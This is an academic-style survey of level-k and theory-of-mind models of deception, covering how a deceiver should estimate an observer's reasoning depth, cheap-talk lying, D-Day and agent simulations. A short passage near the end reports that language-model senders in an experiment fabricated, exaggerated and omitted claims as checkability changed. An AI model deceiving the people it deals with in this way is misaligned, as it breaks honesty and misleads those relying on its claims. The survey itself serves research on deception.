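An observer's level can also change. Gill and Rosokha classified more students as level 2, and fewer as level 1, in the last of 25 games than in the first. Ordinary Bayesian updating reacts slowly to such changes. After ten moves of paper in the example above, an opponent who switched to level 2 would have to play scissors ten times before the two levels looked equally likely. The model in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* addresses this by giving older evidence less and less weight.

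A deceiver might learn the observer's level faster by making a move just to see how the observer reacts. Albrecht and Stone warn that such experiments can influence the other party in unintended ways. A clumsy test could make the observer suspicious, and what the deceiver learned from the test may then no longer apply.

### Which error costs more?

Since the estimate may be wrong, it helps to know which way to lean. In a game where both players have the same options, a player who underestimates the opponent by one level makes exactly the same move as the opponent. A player who overestimates by one level goes one step too far. Against a level-2 opponent, the results are as follows:

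| Game | Correct estimate | One level too low | One level too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 game | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 196 | 195 | 195 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | win | tie | loss |
| Two-thirds game, large group | win | tie with everyone | win |

Overestimating the observer's level is worse than underestimating it in the first and third games, better in the last, and no different in the Traveler's Dilemma, so there is no general answer, even for errors of a single level.

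*When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn't*, by Cutler and Staelin, is the most systematic study of the question. They simulated games in which two players take turns choosing between two branches of a tree, for up to ten moves. Each position's value, between 0 and 1, is the first player's share, and the second player gets the rest. Skill is the number of moves a player can see ahead. To exploit the other's short sight, the more skilled player has to know how many moves the other can see. Cutler and Staelin compared the results when this player judged that number correctly, overestimated it by one and underestimated it by one, using 2,000 random trees for each combination of settings.

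Players who estimated their opponent's level correctly earned the most on average, followed by those who overestimated it and then those who underestimated it. Overestimating is probably the milder error here because it makes a player cautious. Someone who expects a far-sighted opponent guards against clever replies, and if the opponent misses those replies, the precautions are unnecessary but mostly harmless. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who prepares for a cleverer opponent has no protection against a simpler one.

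The gaps shrank as the opponent became more skilled and as the first move became more decisive.

Taking effort into account can change which estimate of the opponent is best. Cutler and Staelin assume only that thinking takes more effort when a player examines more positions. A player who underestimates the opponent can rule out more branches early and so examines the fewest positions, while a player who overestimates the opponent examines the most. Overestimating earns less than a correct estimate and takes more effort, so it is never better. Underestimating also earns less, but it saves effort and can come out ahead of a correct estimate. This is more likely if thinking takes a lot of effort, the opponent is skilled, or the first move decides a lot. Since Cutler and Staelin don't say how heavily effort counts against earnings, they show that this can happen but not how often.

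The finding that overestimating the observer's level never helps applies only when the alternative is a correct estimate. A deceiver who doesn't know the level can only choose which way to err. If thinking takes little effort, overestimating beats underestimating in these simulations.

The study also makes several assumptions that matter for deception. The players see every move and have directly opposed interests. They hold one fixed belief about each other and never learn, and their errors never exceed one step. Depth means how far ahead a player looks in the game, which is not quite the same as thinking about what someone thinks. Because every payoff is between 0 and 1, no mistake can be catastrophic.

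In a trust game, a deceiver who underestimates the other player can be exposed. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) reports simulations in which an investor repeatedly entrusts money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back and is inclined to exploit the investor. The exploitation succeeded when the trustee reasoned one level deeper than the investor, but an investor who reasoned one level deeper than the trustee saw through the deception and invested less.

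Observers can also misjudge depth. Wagner and colleagues point out that an observer who reasons too shallowly may miss malicious intent, while one who reasons too deeply about a cooperative partner may see a threat that isn't there. An observer who reasons too deeply could treat an honest partner harshly, and might also catch a deceiver who expected a shallow observer.

### Does severe punishment justify preparing for the deepest observer?

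The most natural objection to choosing the depth that works best on average is that a spy who faces execution if caught seems to have good reason to prepare for the cleverest interrogator, however unlikely that interrogator is. Whether this objection holds depends on whether a trick designed for a clever observer also works on a simple one.

In the four-box game, suppose the hider believes there is a 70% chance that the seeker is at level 2 and will open the third box, and a 30% chance that the seeker is at level 4 and will open one of the other three at random. A hider preparing for a level-4 seeker would use the third box, but the seeker has a 70% chance of finding the prize there and only a 10% chance of finding it in any one of the other boxes. A harsher penalty doesn't change which box is better, because the hider still wants the smallest chance of discovery. The third box is better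 only if the chance of a level-4 seeker is above 75%.

A hider who doesn't know the seeker's level, or doesn't trust the estimate, can pick one of the four boxes at random. The seeker then finds the prize a quarter of the time, however deeply the seeker reasons. This is a *minimax strategy*, one that guarantees a payoff whatever the opponent does. But against the seeker described above, it raises the chance of discovery from 10% to 25%. Preparing for the deepest seeker offers no such guarantee, since a level-2 seeker would find the prize every time.

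The penalty does affect whether to attempt the deception at all. If success is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and discovery is worth −F, then with a 10% chance of discovery, an attempt is better on average than doing nothing only if F is less than 9.

The objection holds for games in which a deeper move also works against shallow opponents. In the Traveler's Dilemma, any request below the other player's wins the bonus. Suppose the opponent has a 90% chance of asking for 150 and a 10% chance of asking for 140. With the usual bonus and penalty of 2, asking for 149 earns 149.7 on average and asking for 139 earns 141, so it is better to prepare for the likelier opponent. If the bonus and penalty are 50 instead, 149 earns 188.1 on average and 139 earns 189, so it is better to prepare for the deeper-reasoning opponent, even though the chance of meeting one is only 10%.

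## How does the rule work when the moves are lies and truths?

So far the players have chosen boxes, numbers and sums of money, but a deceiver more often has to choose what to say. Suppose a coin is tossed and only the sender, who is the deceiver, sees how it lands. The sender says "heads" or "tails", and then the receiver, who is the observer, guesses which it was. The receiver earns 1 if the guess is correct, the sender earns 1 if it is wrong, and the other player earns nothing. Economists call messages like these *cheap talk*, because sending one doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything.

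In equilibrium, the messages carry no information. If they did, the receiver would use it to guess better, and the sender would do better to send uninformative ones. So the receiver ignores them, and each side wins half the time. Yet people do fool their enemies with cheap talk, as Crawford and colleagues point out, and the literal meaning of the words plays a large part in how they do it.

The level-k model gives literal meaning a role through its usual anchor for messages, an honest sender and a trusting receiver.

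| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | believes |
| 1 | lies | believes |
| 2 | lies | inverts |
| 3 | tells the truth | inverts |
| 4 | tells the truth | believes |
| 5 | lies | believes |

A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe the message, and so lies. A level-2 receiver expects that lie and guesses the opposite of what the sender says. A level-3 sender expects the receiver to guess the opposite, and so tells the truth. A level-4 receiver expects the truth and believes the message. The pattern repeats every four levels.

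Now suppose the receiver is at level 1. A level-2 sender who sees heads says "tails", the receiver guesses tails, and the sender wins. A level-3 sender expects the receiver to invert the message, so he says "heads" and loses because the receiver believes him. A level-4 sender makes the same mistake. Both attempt a double bluff and end up telling the truth to someone who trusts them, as a level-0 sender would. A level-5 sender lies again and wins.

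Whether a small misjudgement matters depends on the receiver's level.

| Receiver | Sender one level too low | Correct sender | Sender one level too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | wins | wins | loses |
| Level 2 | loses | wins | wins |
| Level 3 | wins | wins | loses |
| Level 4 | loses | wins | wins |

The sender only needs to know whether the receiver will believe the message, not the receiver's level. If the receiver believes it with probability q, a lie wins with probability q and the truth wins with probability 1 − q, so the sender should lie whenever q is above one half. Suppose 40% of receivers are at level 1, 35% at level 2 and 25% at level 4. A lie fools those at levels 1 and 4, so it wins 65% of the time. The average level is 2.1, so a sender who aimed one level above the average would play at level 3, tell the truth and win only 35% of the time.

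The table also depends on the anchor. In a model of communication that Crawford and colleagues discuss, Tore Ellingsen and Robert Östling assume that a level-0 receiver acts at random and that senders prefer honesty when they have nothing to gain from lying. Under those assumptions, the level-1 sender in the coin game tells the truth, and senders at levels 2 and 3 lie. A level-3 sender would then beat a level-1 receiver after all, and the first sender to lose by reasoning too deeply would be at level 4.

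### Deceiving by telling the truth

In Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao has to choose between an easy main road and the rough Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road, and runs into Kongming's men. Crawford and colleagues put Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. Kongming's trick would have failed against a level-1 general, who would have believed the fires and taken the main road.

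People in laboratory experiments also try to deceive by telling the truth, but they often misjudge whether the receiver will believe them. In *Deception through telling the truth*, Sutter (2007) paired 285 senders with 285 receivers. The sender knew that option A paid the receiver more and option B paid the sender more, and told the receiver which option was supposedly better for them. The receiver then chose an option. Sutter ran three versions with different sums of money, and in each, between 25% and 32% of senders told the truth while expecting the receiver to pick the other option. These senders expected only about a third of receivers to follow the message, but 72% did.

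That mistake could be expensive. In the version with the most at stake for senders, option B paid them €15 and option A €5, and receivers followed 74% of messages. Receivers couldn't tell true messages from false ones, so a lie earned about €12.40 on average and the truth about €7.60.

Some of those truthful senders may have told the truth because they disliked lying. To find out, Sutter had teams play the same game and filmed their discussions, which showed that most of the teams that told the truth were trying to deceive. The receivers might well have been more suspicious if they had known that the sender's interests clashed with theirs, but they didn't know this and never saw the payoffs.

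Conscience probably played some part. Only 35% of senders lied when a successful lie gained them €1 and cost the receiver €10, but 59% lied when it gained them €10 at the same cost to the receiver. In the coin game, lying itself carries no penalty.

### Sophisticated players on D-Day

In 1944 the Allies faked preparations for a landing at Calais and landed in Normandy, while the Germans kept their defences at Calais. In level-k terms, the Allies look like a level-2 sender, and the Germans look like a level-1 receiver, or perhaps a level-4 receiver who inverted the message one time too many. So a deceiver can fool an observer who reasons more deeply than the deceiver does, if the observer's extra steps lead back to believing the message.

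Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from this case and asks what happens when some people on each side don't follow a level-k rule at all. The slides for *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give the Allies these payoffs, and the Germans get the same numbers with the sign reversed:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
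| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

Calais is closer to England, so an undefended Calais is worth more than an undefended Normandy. Without messages, the Allies would attack Calais 40% of the time in equilibrium, the Germans would defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies would earn 0.2 on average.

In Crawford's model, each side has two kinds of player. *Mortal* players follow a level-k rule at level 1 or above. *Sophisticated* players know how common each kind is on both sides and play an equilibrium strategy given that mix. Their beliefs about the whole population are correct, so they are not simply mortal players at a higher level.

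Mortal senders at levels 1 and 2 announce Normandy, and those at levels 3 and 4 announce Calais. All of them expect their message to draw the Germans to Normandy, so they all attack Calais. A Sophisticated German can exploit the fact that they attack Calais whichever message they send.

When Sophisticated players are rare on both sides, a Sophisticated German defends Calais whatever the message, because almost every attack comes there. A Sophisticated Allied commander can't influence that German, so he aims the message at the Mortal Germans. If more of them believe messages than invert them, he announces Calais and attacks Normandy. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) uses this result to explain why the Allies chose Normandy, the less valuable target, and why an intelligent enemy would leave it undefended. The Sophisticated German loses to the occasional Sophisticated attacker because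 defending Calais is the best response to all the others.

Crawford adds that no sensible equilibrium has Sophisticated senders going for the bigger prize. With the payoffs above, this needs a condition. Let b be the share of Germans who believe messages, v the share who invert them and s the share who are Sophisticated and always defend Calais. Then the Allies earn

- b + s − v from announcing Calais and attacking Normandy, and
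- 2b − v − s from announcing Normandy and attacking Calais.

Normandy is the better target only if the share of Sophisticated Germans, s, is more than half the share of believers, b. With 50% believers, 20% inverters and 30% Sophisticated Germans, attacking Normandy earns the Allies 0.6 and attacking Calais earns 0.5. With 60%, 30% and 10%, Normandy earns 0.4 and Calais earns 0.8, so the Allies should attack Calais. The slides exaggerate the payoffs to make the game easier to follow. If an undefended Calais were worth 1.2 instead of 2, Normandy would be the better target in both cases.

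When Sophisticated players are common on both sides, messages stop mattering. Suppose 30% of Germans believe the announcement, 20% invert it and 50% are Sophisticated. After "Calais", the believers defend Calais, and enough Sophisticated Germans join them to make 60%. After "Normandy", the inverters defend Calais, and more of the Sophisticated Germans join them, again making 60%. The Allies would like to fool the believers, but they can't tell which type of German commander they face, and they lose against the other types whatever they gain against believers.

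Believers can do as well as Sophisticated Germans only if some of the Allies are Sophisticated too. A believer who meets a level-2 liar loses, however many Germans are Sophisticated. But in this equilibrium, Sophisticated Allies attack Normandy so often that only 40% of the attacks after either message are at Calais, and a German who takes every message literally does as well on average as a Sophisticated one. With these payoffs, this equilibrium requires at least 60% of Allied commanders to be Sophisticated, and believers and inverters can each make up at most 40% of the Germans.

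Sophisticated players earn more than Mortals while they are rare. Crawford and colleagues argue that Sophisticated players would therefore become more common, but only until messages stopped mattering. Both kinds of player then earn the same, so they can coexist in the long run.

### Lies that come in sizes

Someone selling a car doesn't have to choose between the truth and its opposite, because a seller can exaggerate a little or a lot. Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer ran an experiment with messages of this kind, which Crawford analyses in the same slides. The sender sees a number S from 1 to 5 and reports a number, and the receiver then chooses a number A. The receiver wants A to equal S, and the sender wants it to be higher by b. The sender's payoff is

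110 − 20 × |S + b − A|^1.4,

and the receiver's payoff has the same form without the b.

A level-0 sender reports S. If we count levels as in the coin game, senders at levels 1 and 2 add b, those at levels 3 and 4 add 2b, and a level-5 sender adds 3b. Receivers at levels 0 and 1 take the report literally, those at levels 2 and 3 subtract b, and so on. Crawford groups the levels differently, but the sequence is the same. Suppose b is 1, the true number is 2 and the receiver is at level 1.

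| Sender's level | Report | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 90 |
| 1 or 2 | 3 | 110 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 57 |

A level-3 sender exaggerates to offset a discount that this receiver doesn't apply, so the receiver believes more than the sender wanted and the sender loses 20 points. In the coin game, the same misjudgement loses everything at level 3 but does no harm at level 5. In the sender's game, each larger exaggeration takes the sender further from the best outcome, much as each extra step does in the Traveler's Dilemma.

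Wang, Spezio and Camerer found that most senders exaggerated when interests differed, and that most receivers trusted the reports more than they should have. In stock markets, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar similarly found that small traders followed analysts' recommendations almost literally, while large investors discounted them somewhat. An analyst who exaggerates by more than large investors discount will therefore mislead small traders even more.

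### A buyer who hides what she likes

Actions can deceive as well as words. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer whose shopping habits give away what she would be willing to pay. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer has to buy one. Her total payoff is

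(value of the first fruit − distance walked) + (value of the second fruit − price paid),

and the seller earns the price. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values, and at the start considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely.

Both follow the level-k rule. The paper numbers its players from −1 to 3. These correspond to levels 0 to 4 here, with buyers at the even levels and sellers at the odd ones.

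**The level-0 buyer** ignores the seller and usually takes whichever fruit is worth the walk, though her choices are slightly random. At the noise level in Alon and colleagues' main plots, if she values the apple at r and it is d steps away, she takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r−d))). If the apple is 8 steps away, she takes it half the time when she values it at 8, and only about 5% of the time when she values it at 5.

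**The level-1 seller** assumes that the buyer chooses in this way and uses Bayes' rule to infer her values from her choice. He then sets the price that maximises the price times the probability of a sale. If the buyer walked 8 steps for the apple, it is probably worth at least 8 to her, so he charges just under 8.

**The level-2 buyer** works through the seller's reasoning before she takes a step. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and she values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If she walks to the orange, she gains 0.5, but the seller learns how much she likes oranges. If he then charges 9 for an orange, she gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. If she takes the apple instead, she loses 0.5, but the seller learns little. If he then charges 5 for each fruit, she buys the orange, gains 4.5 and ends up with 4. These prices are invented, but the simulated buyer also hides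 her preference this way, taking the apple when it is within about 2 steps, whichever fruit she prefers.

The level-2 buyer also misleads the seller in a subtler way. When the apple is 7 steps away, a level-0 buyer starts to favour it once it is worth 7 to her, but the level-2 buyer waits until it is worth about 7.5. The seller therefore underestimates how much she likes apples and charges less for them.

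**The level-3 seller** expects all this. If the buyer takes an apple from 1 step away, he knows she would have done so whichever fruit she preferred, so he learns nothing and prices both fruits alike. As the apple gets further away, he raises its price, but by less than the extra distance would suggest. Once the apple is further away than the orange, taking it becomes strong evidence that she really likes apples, because a buyer trying to mislead him would have taken the orange.

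**The level-4 buyer** can play only a few small tricks on the seller, and only when the two fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise she has to behave much like the level-2 buyer, because any other choice would lead this suspicious seller to overcharge her for the fruit she prefers.

Deception and suspicion arise because the players maximise their own earnings and can model each other. The program does not reward either behaviour directly.

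Alon and colleagues measure the deception in three ways. One is the *mutual information* between the buyer's values and her first choice, which is how much the choice reveals about the values. Under the choice rule above, a level-0 buyer's choice reveals about 0.54 bits when the fruits are equally far away and about 0.23 bits when one of them is 1 step away. A level-2 buyer who always takes the nearby fruit reveals nothing. The level-4 buyer reveals less than the level-2 buyer at some distances and more at others, and her total over all distances can't be much lower than the level-2 buyer's.

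They measure the seller's trust by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between his beliefs before and after he sees the buyer's choice. It is zero if the choice doesn't change his mind. The level-1 seller changes his mind after every choice, but the level-3 seller doesn't when one fruit is very close. The same formula, applied to what the buyer does and what the seller thinks she does, measures how badly he misunderstands her. The level-1 seller badly misunderstands the level-2 buyer, while the level-3 seller is only slightly wrong about the level-4 buyer.

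This is why Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of greater depth are asymptotic: they level off as depth increases. The buyer gains a lot from her first step into deception, but very little from the next step, after the seller has responded with broad scepticism. They limit the claim to settings like theirs and attribute much of the effect to the level-3 seller's cautious prices.

In the coin game, by contrast, the advantage keeps switching between sender and receiver, however many levels deep they reason. A sender who always lies reveals a full bit each time, as much as one who never lies. A receiver who expects lies therefore has good reason to invert them, and a deeper sender can exploit that habit. The level-2 buyer, however, takes the nearby fruit whichever fruit she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference. The seller then ignores her choice, which leaves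 a deeper buyer no belief to manipulate.

Reasoning too many levels deep probably does little harm in the fruit game as well. A level-4 buyer who mistook a level-1 seller for a level-3 seller would still behave much like the level-2 buyer who fools the level-1 seller.

### What these models leave out

In all of these games the players meet only once, but a real deceiver may have a reputation to protect. In a model by Joel Sobel that Crawford describes, an enemy posing as a friend tells the truth until an important enough chance to lie comes along.

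In the coin game, planning ahead can change when the sender should lie. Suppose the sender plays nine rounds worth 1 each and then a tenth worth 20, against a receiver who believes every message until it discovers a lie and guesses at random from then on. A sender who lies in the first round wins 1 and then, on average, half of the remaining 28, for a total of 15. A sender who tells the truth nine times and lies in the last round earns 20. A level-2 sender who looked only at the current round would lie at once, so in this case planning ahead gains more than another level of reasoning.

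*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists extended conversation and a reliable record among the possible sources of credibility. The receiver's existing beliefs matter too. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), some of the simulated receivers give less credit to a message the further it departs from their current opinion. The liars therefore state what they think the receiver believes, shifted slightly in the direction they want. More advanced receivers treat a message as a probable lie if it matches the speaker's likely guess at their opinion plus a small distortion.

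The receivers in these games also can't check anything. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), language models played senders and receivers in hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales, where the receiver could pay to check only some claims. A sender whose claim failed a fully reliable check paid a penalty. The sender could also leave things out, which the coin game doesn't allow. Silence looks suspicious when evidence is easy to provide and check, but it may be innocent when evidence is hard to provide or sometimes unavailable. The language-model senders shifted between fabricating, exaggerating and omitting as the amount of checkable information changed. A level-k sender who can only lie or tell the truth doesn't have most of these choices, and an observer who can check a claim may not need to work out the sender's motives.

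Finally, a sender who sends only one message can't contradict herself, but a spy who claims to have arrived by train may have to name the station, the platform and the weather, and repeat the same answers a week later. Ten statements make 45 pairs, any of which might clash. Keeping them consistent takes memory and a good knowledge of the facts rather than another level of reasoning about the interrogator.

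## What happens when agents of different depths play each other?

A level-3 player who loses to a level-1 opponent in one round will make the same mistake in the next, because the level-k model doesn't include learning. Opponents who meet repeatedly usually do learn. In a tournament for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, a program that moved at random got only an average score. The champion in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and also allowed for opponents who were looking for patterns in its own.

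The example comes from *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), in which de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij investigated how many such steps are worth adding. They were testing the idea that higher-order theory of mind evolved because it helped individuals deceive and manipulate others. They simulated agents of orders 0 to 4, numbered like the k-ToM agents, so an order-k agent can reason up to level k+1.

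### How an agent falls back on a lower order

An order-0 agent keeps a probability for each of the opponent's possible moves and updates it after every round:

new probability = (1 − λ) × old probability + λ × (1 if the opponent made this move, otherwise 0).

The *learning speed* λ is between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent remembers only the last round, and at 0 it never learns.

An order-1 agent does the same, but it also keeps a record of its own moves, as its opponent might. It works out the best move from the opponent's point of view and predicts that the opponent will play it. The predicted move gets a weight of c, a number between 0 and 1 called the agent's *confidence*, and the order-0 probabilities share the remaining 1 − c.

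Suppose an agent's order-0 record gives rock 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%. On that record alone, its best move is paper. Reasoning at order 1, however, the agent predicts that the opponent will play paper. If its confidence c in that prediction is 0.9, it puts the probability of paper at 93% and plays scissors. With this record, it plays scissors whenever c is above one third. Below that it plays paper, as an order-0 agent would.

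Confidence, c, starts at zero. A correct prediction changes it to (1 − λ)c + λ and a wrong one to (1 − λ)c, where λ is the learning speed. When λ is 0.6, one correct prediction raises confidence from 0 to 0.6, and two wrong ones lower it from 0.9 to about 0.14. A fast learner can therefore adopt or abandon a higher order within a round or two.

Agents of order 2 and above have a separate confidence in each order. If order 1 and order 2 both predict the right move, only the agent's confidence in order 1 rises. Its confidence in order 2 rises only when order 2 is right and order 1 is wrong. De Weerd and colleagues chose this rule because it makes agents less likely to overestimate their opponents, which leads to overshoot.

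### Third-order agents win by very little

The agents played four zero-sum games, including rock-paper-scissors and two five-move versions of it. In "elemental" rock-paper-scissors, each move beats exactly one other, while in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each move beats two others. Each match lasted 20 rounds against the same opponent, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the results of 500 matches for every combination of learning speeds.

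The fourth game, Limited Bidding, requires planning. Each player has five tokens, worth 1 to 5, and bids a different one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round. The agents played 50 games of it in a row.

| Deeper agent and opponent | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 against order 0 | wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
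| Order 2 against order 1 | wins by slightly less | wins if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| Order 3 against order 2 | usually wins by a small margin | barely wins |
| Order 4 against order 3 | the faster learner wins | usually a tie |

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scored 1 and a loss −1, the order-3 agent averaged more than 0.5 only against opponents that didn't learn at all. A fast-learning order-3 agent even lost on average to slow-learning order-2 opponents.

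One possible reason is that a game with three moves allows only three different predictions, so a fourth line of reasoning has nothing new to predict. The elemental version tested this with five moves. The order-3 agent did better against opponents that never learned, but still beat ordinary order-2 opponents by only a small margin.

The opponent's predictability mattered more. In the lizard-Spock version, two moves are equally good replies to any given move, so knowing what an opponent expects doesn't settle what it will do. Deeper agents gained less here. An order-2 agent even lost to order-1 opponents when it learned slowly, and an order-2 agent needed a learning speed above 0.7 to be reasonably sure of winning.

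De Weerd and colleagues attribute the order-3 agent's poor showing against the order-2 agent to a repeating cycle. Both agents start out playing as if they were of order 0. Each notices that its order-1 predictions are correct and moves up to order 1, and then both move up to order 2 in the same way. At that point, all the order-2 agent's predictions fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like an order-0 agent. The order-3 agent responds by playing at order 1, which the order-2 agent recognises, and the cycle repeats. The order-2 agent never understands what the order-3 agent is doing, but it is hard to exploit because it keeps changing its strategy.

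In further simulations of rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from using their resources to remember the opponent's past moves than to model its mind. Limited Bidding was complex enough for theory of mind to give agents a benefit that memory could not.

### The informational cost of sophistication

Devaine and colleagues ran a similar contest between their k-ToM agents. They paired each order from 0 to 4 with every order, including itself. Each pair played 500 games of two-box hide-and-seek, with 512 rounds per game. Whenever the orders differed, the deeper agent won on average, but it won by less as the gap between the orders grew. For example, a 1-ToM agent beat a 0-ToM opponent by more than a 4-ToM agent did.

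They call this loss an informational cost. This report uses *informational cost of sophistication* to mean the predictive accuracy an agent loses because it has to learn more unknowns about its opponent. The term doesn't include the effort of thinking, which carries no penalty for these agents.

A 1-ToM agent has to estimate its opponent's learning speed and the noise in its opponent's choices. A 2-ToM agent has to estimate both for a possible 0-ToM opponent and again for a possible 1-ToM opponent, and also work out which of them it is facing, which makes five unknowns. By the same count, a 4-ToM agent has nine. All these agents have to learn from the same evidence, a single choice of left or right per round.

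The extra possibilities are useful if the opponent is a 3-ToM agent, but against a 0-ToM opponent they are just more wrong explanations to rule out. The 1-ToM agent never considers them, so it predicts the 0-ToM opponent better.

De Weerd and colleagues, by contrast, report that their agents did about as well when they were several orders above the opponent as when they were one order above. The difference probably comes from how the two kinds of agent handle what they don't know. De Weerd and colleagues' agents assume that an opponent learns at the same speed as they do, and they have no confidence in a higher order until a lower one has failed, so unused orders do little harm to their performance. A k-ToM agent has to consider every lower order from the start, each with its own unknown settings.

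In both sets of simulations, one extra level of reasoning was enough to fool the simplest learner. In hide-and-seek, 0-ToM agents were wrong about nearly every move by a 1-ToM opponent, while the 1-ToM agents predicted the 0-ToM agents' moves very well. When two agents of the same order met, neither could predict the other better than chance. Each was designed to assume that its opponent was less sophisticated, and agents of order 2 and above nearly always concluded that the opponent was exactly one order below them.

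### Why learners seldom lose by being deeper

These results seem to conflict with the earlier examples of overshoot, since an agent two or more orders above its opponent still wins.

The conflict disappears once we distinguish the highest level an agent can play at from the level it plays at. A level-3 player always plays at level 3, while an order-2 agent can play at level 3 but plays at a lower level if that predicts the opponent better.

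In rock-paper-scissors with rock as the anchor, a level-3 player plays rock and loses all 20 rounds to a level-1 opponent, who always plays paper. An order-2 agent from the model by de Weerd and colleagues can reason as deeply as the level-3 player, but it beats this opponent. Its order-0 record soon contains a lot of paper, which favours playing scissors. Its order-1 and order-2 reasoning both predict that the opponent will anticipate scissors and switch to rock. Because the opponent keeps playing paper, the agent's confidence in both orders falls towards zero. After a few rounds it stops using them and continues to win with scissors.

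The rule about playing one level above the opponent therefore still holds. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij state in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* that, for their agents, the best response to a partner who reasons at order k is to reason at order k+1, and any other order is generally worse. Their agents can follow the rule because they can choose any order up to their limit.

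Falling back also requires the agent to meet the same opponent again and to see what the opponent did. In these games, the agent sees the opponent's move after every round and loses little by being wrong once. A deceiver with a single chance has no earlier rounds to learn from and is in much the same position as a level-k player. A deceiver with many chances may never find out which lies the observer believed, and then it can't correct its estimate of the observer's depth.

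### When both sides want to be understood

In zero-sum games, one agent's correct prediction is the other's loss. When both agents gain from understanding each other, the simulations show a more complicated picture than greater depth simply helping even more.

The Tacit Communication Game takes place on a grid of nine squares. Only the sender knows where both players' tokens should end up. The sender moves first and can communicate only through the path of its own token. The receiver then picks a square, and both learn whether they succeeded. If they failed, the receiver doesn't find out which square was correct. De Weerd and colleagues counted how many attempts failed before a pair had succeeded with each of 56 possible goals.

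The table gives the average number of failures. The first figure is for senders who preferred short paths, and the second is for senders who preferred short paths that crossed the receiver's target square, as human senders tend to do.

| | Order-0 receiver | Order-1 receiver | Order-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-0 sender | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
| Order-1 sender | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
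| Order-2 sender | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two order-0 agents do worse than if the receiver had guessed at random. Suppose the sender goes right, up, left and left to mean the top right square, and the receiver picks the middle right square. The sender learns by trial what each path makes the receiver do, so it concludes that this path produces the middle right square. The receiver concludes that the path can mean anything except that square. The next time the sender wants the middle right square, it uses this path, and the receiver is certain to go somewhere else.

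An order-1 receiver solves the problem by considering the failure from the sender's side. It infers that the sender now expects this path to lead to the middle right square, so it goes there the next time. Failures fall from 771 to 49.

If the sender is also of order 1, however, failures rise to 139. The sender reasons that the receiver has ruled out that square, while the receiver reasons that the sender expects it to go there. Each adjusts on the assumption that the other won't, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. With senders who preferred short paths, the best pair was an order-0 sender with an order-1 receiver, and giving either more depth made the pair do worse.

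Order-2 reasoning helped only when the sender's paths crossed the target. In that case, an order-2 sender notices that going right first is ambiguous, because the path crosses two squares that the receiver might take for the target. Going up, right, left and left points only to the top right square. This sender never failed with an order-1 or order-2 receiver. The extra depth helped because the two agents already shared a convention about what a path means.

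Devaine and colleagues found something similar in a game called battle of the sexes, in which two players want to end up in the same place but each prefers a different one. Two 0-ToM agents failed to coordinate, and so did two 1-ToM agents, while pairs of different orders did much better. Among agents of order 2 and above, neither player's order made any difference. 1-ToM agents with deeper partners earned the most, probably because the partner could predict the 1-ToM agent's choice and went along with it.

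Two 2-ToM agents coordinated well even though they were equally deep. After enough rounds, one believed its partner was of order 0 and the other believed its partner was of order 1, so they behaved like a 1-ToM agent and a 2-ToM agent. Two agents can thus work together better when they underestimate each other by different amounts.

Negotiation lies between these cases, since the parties want a deal but disagree about its terms. Researchers have simulated it with Coloured Trails, a game in which players bargain over chips they need to cross a board. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) reports that theory of mind helps more in this game as the environment and the conflicts over resources become more complicated. It also describes a program that learned statistical patterns from records of people playing the game. The program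 performed about as well as agents with explicit theory of mind up to order 2, the highest order tested. Enough experience of a particular game may therefore substitute for reasoning about the other player.

### Why shallow reasoners survive

If deeper agents keep winning, one might expect evolution to favour ever deeper ones. Devaine and colleagues tested this with a standard model of natural selection, in which each type's share of the population changes according to

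growth rate of a type's share = its average payoff − the average payoff of the population.

In pure hide-and-seek, the 0-ToM agents died out first, then the 1-ToM agents, and so on until only 4-ToM agents were left. The 4-ToM agents took over even though they beat the simplest opponents by less than 1-ToM agents did. Each player's gain in this game is the other's loss, so the average payoff of the whole population is always zero. The deepest type earns more than zero against every other type and zero against itself, so its share must grow as long as any other type remains, even if it wins narrowly. The only limit on depth was that the researchers included no orders above 4.

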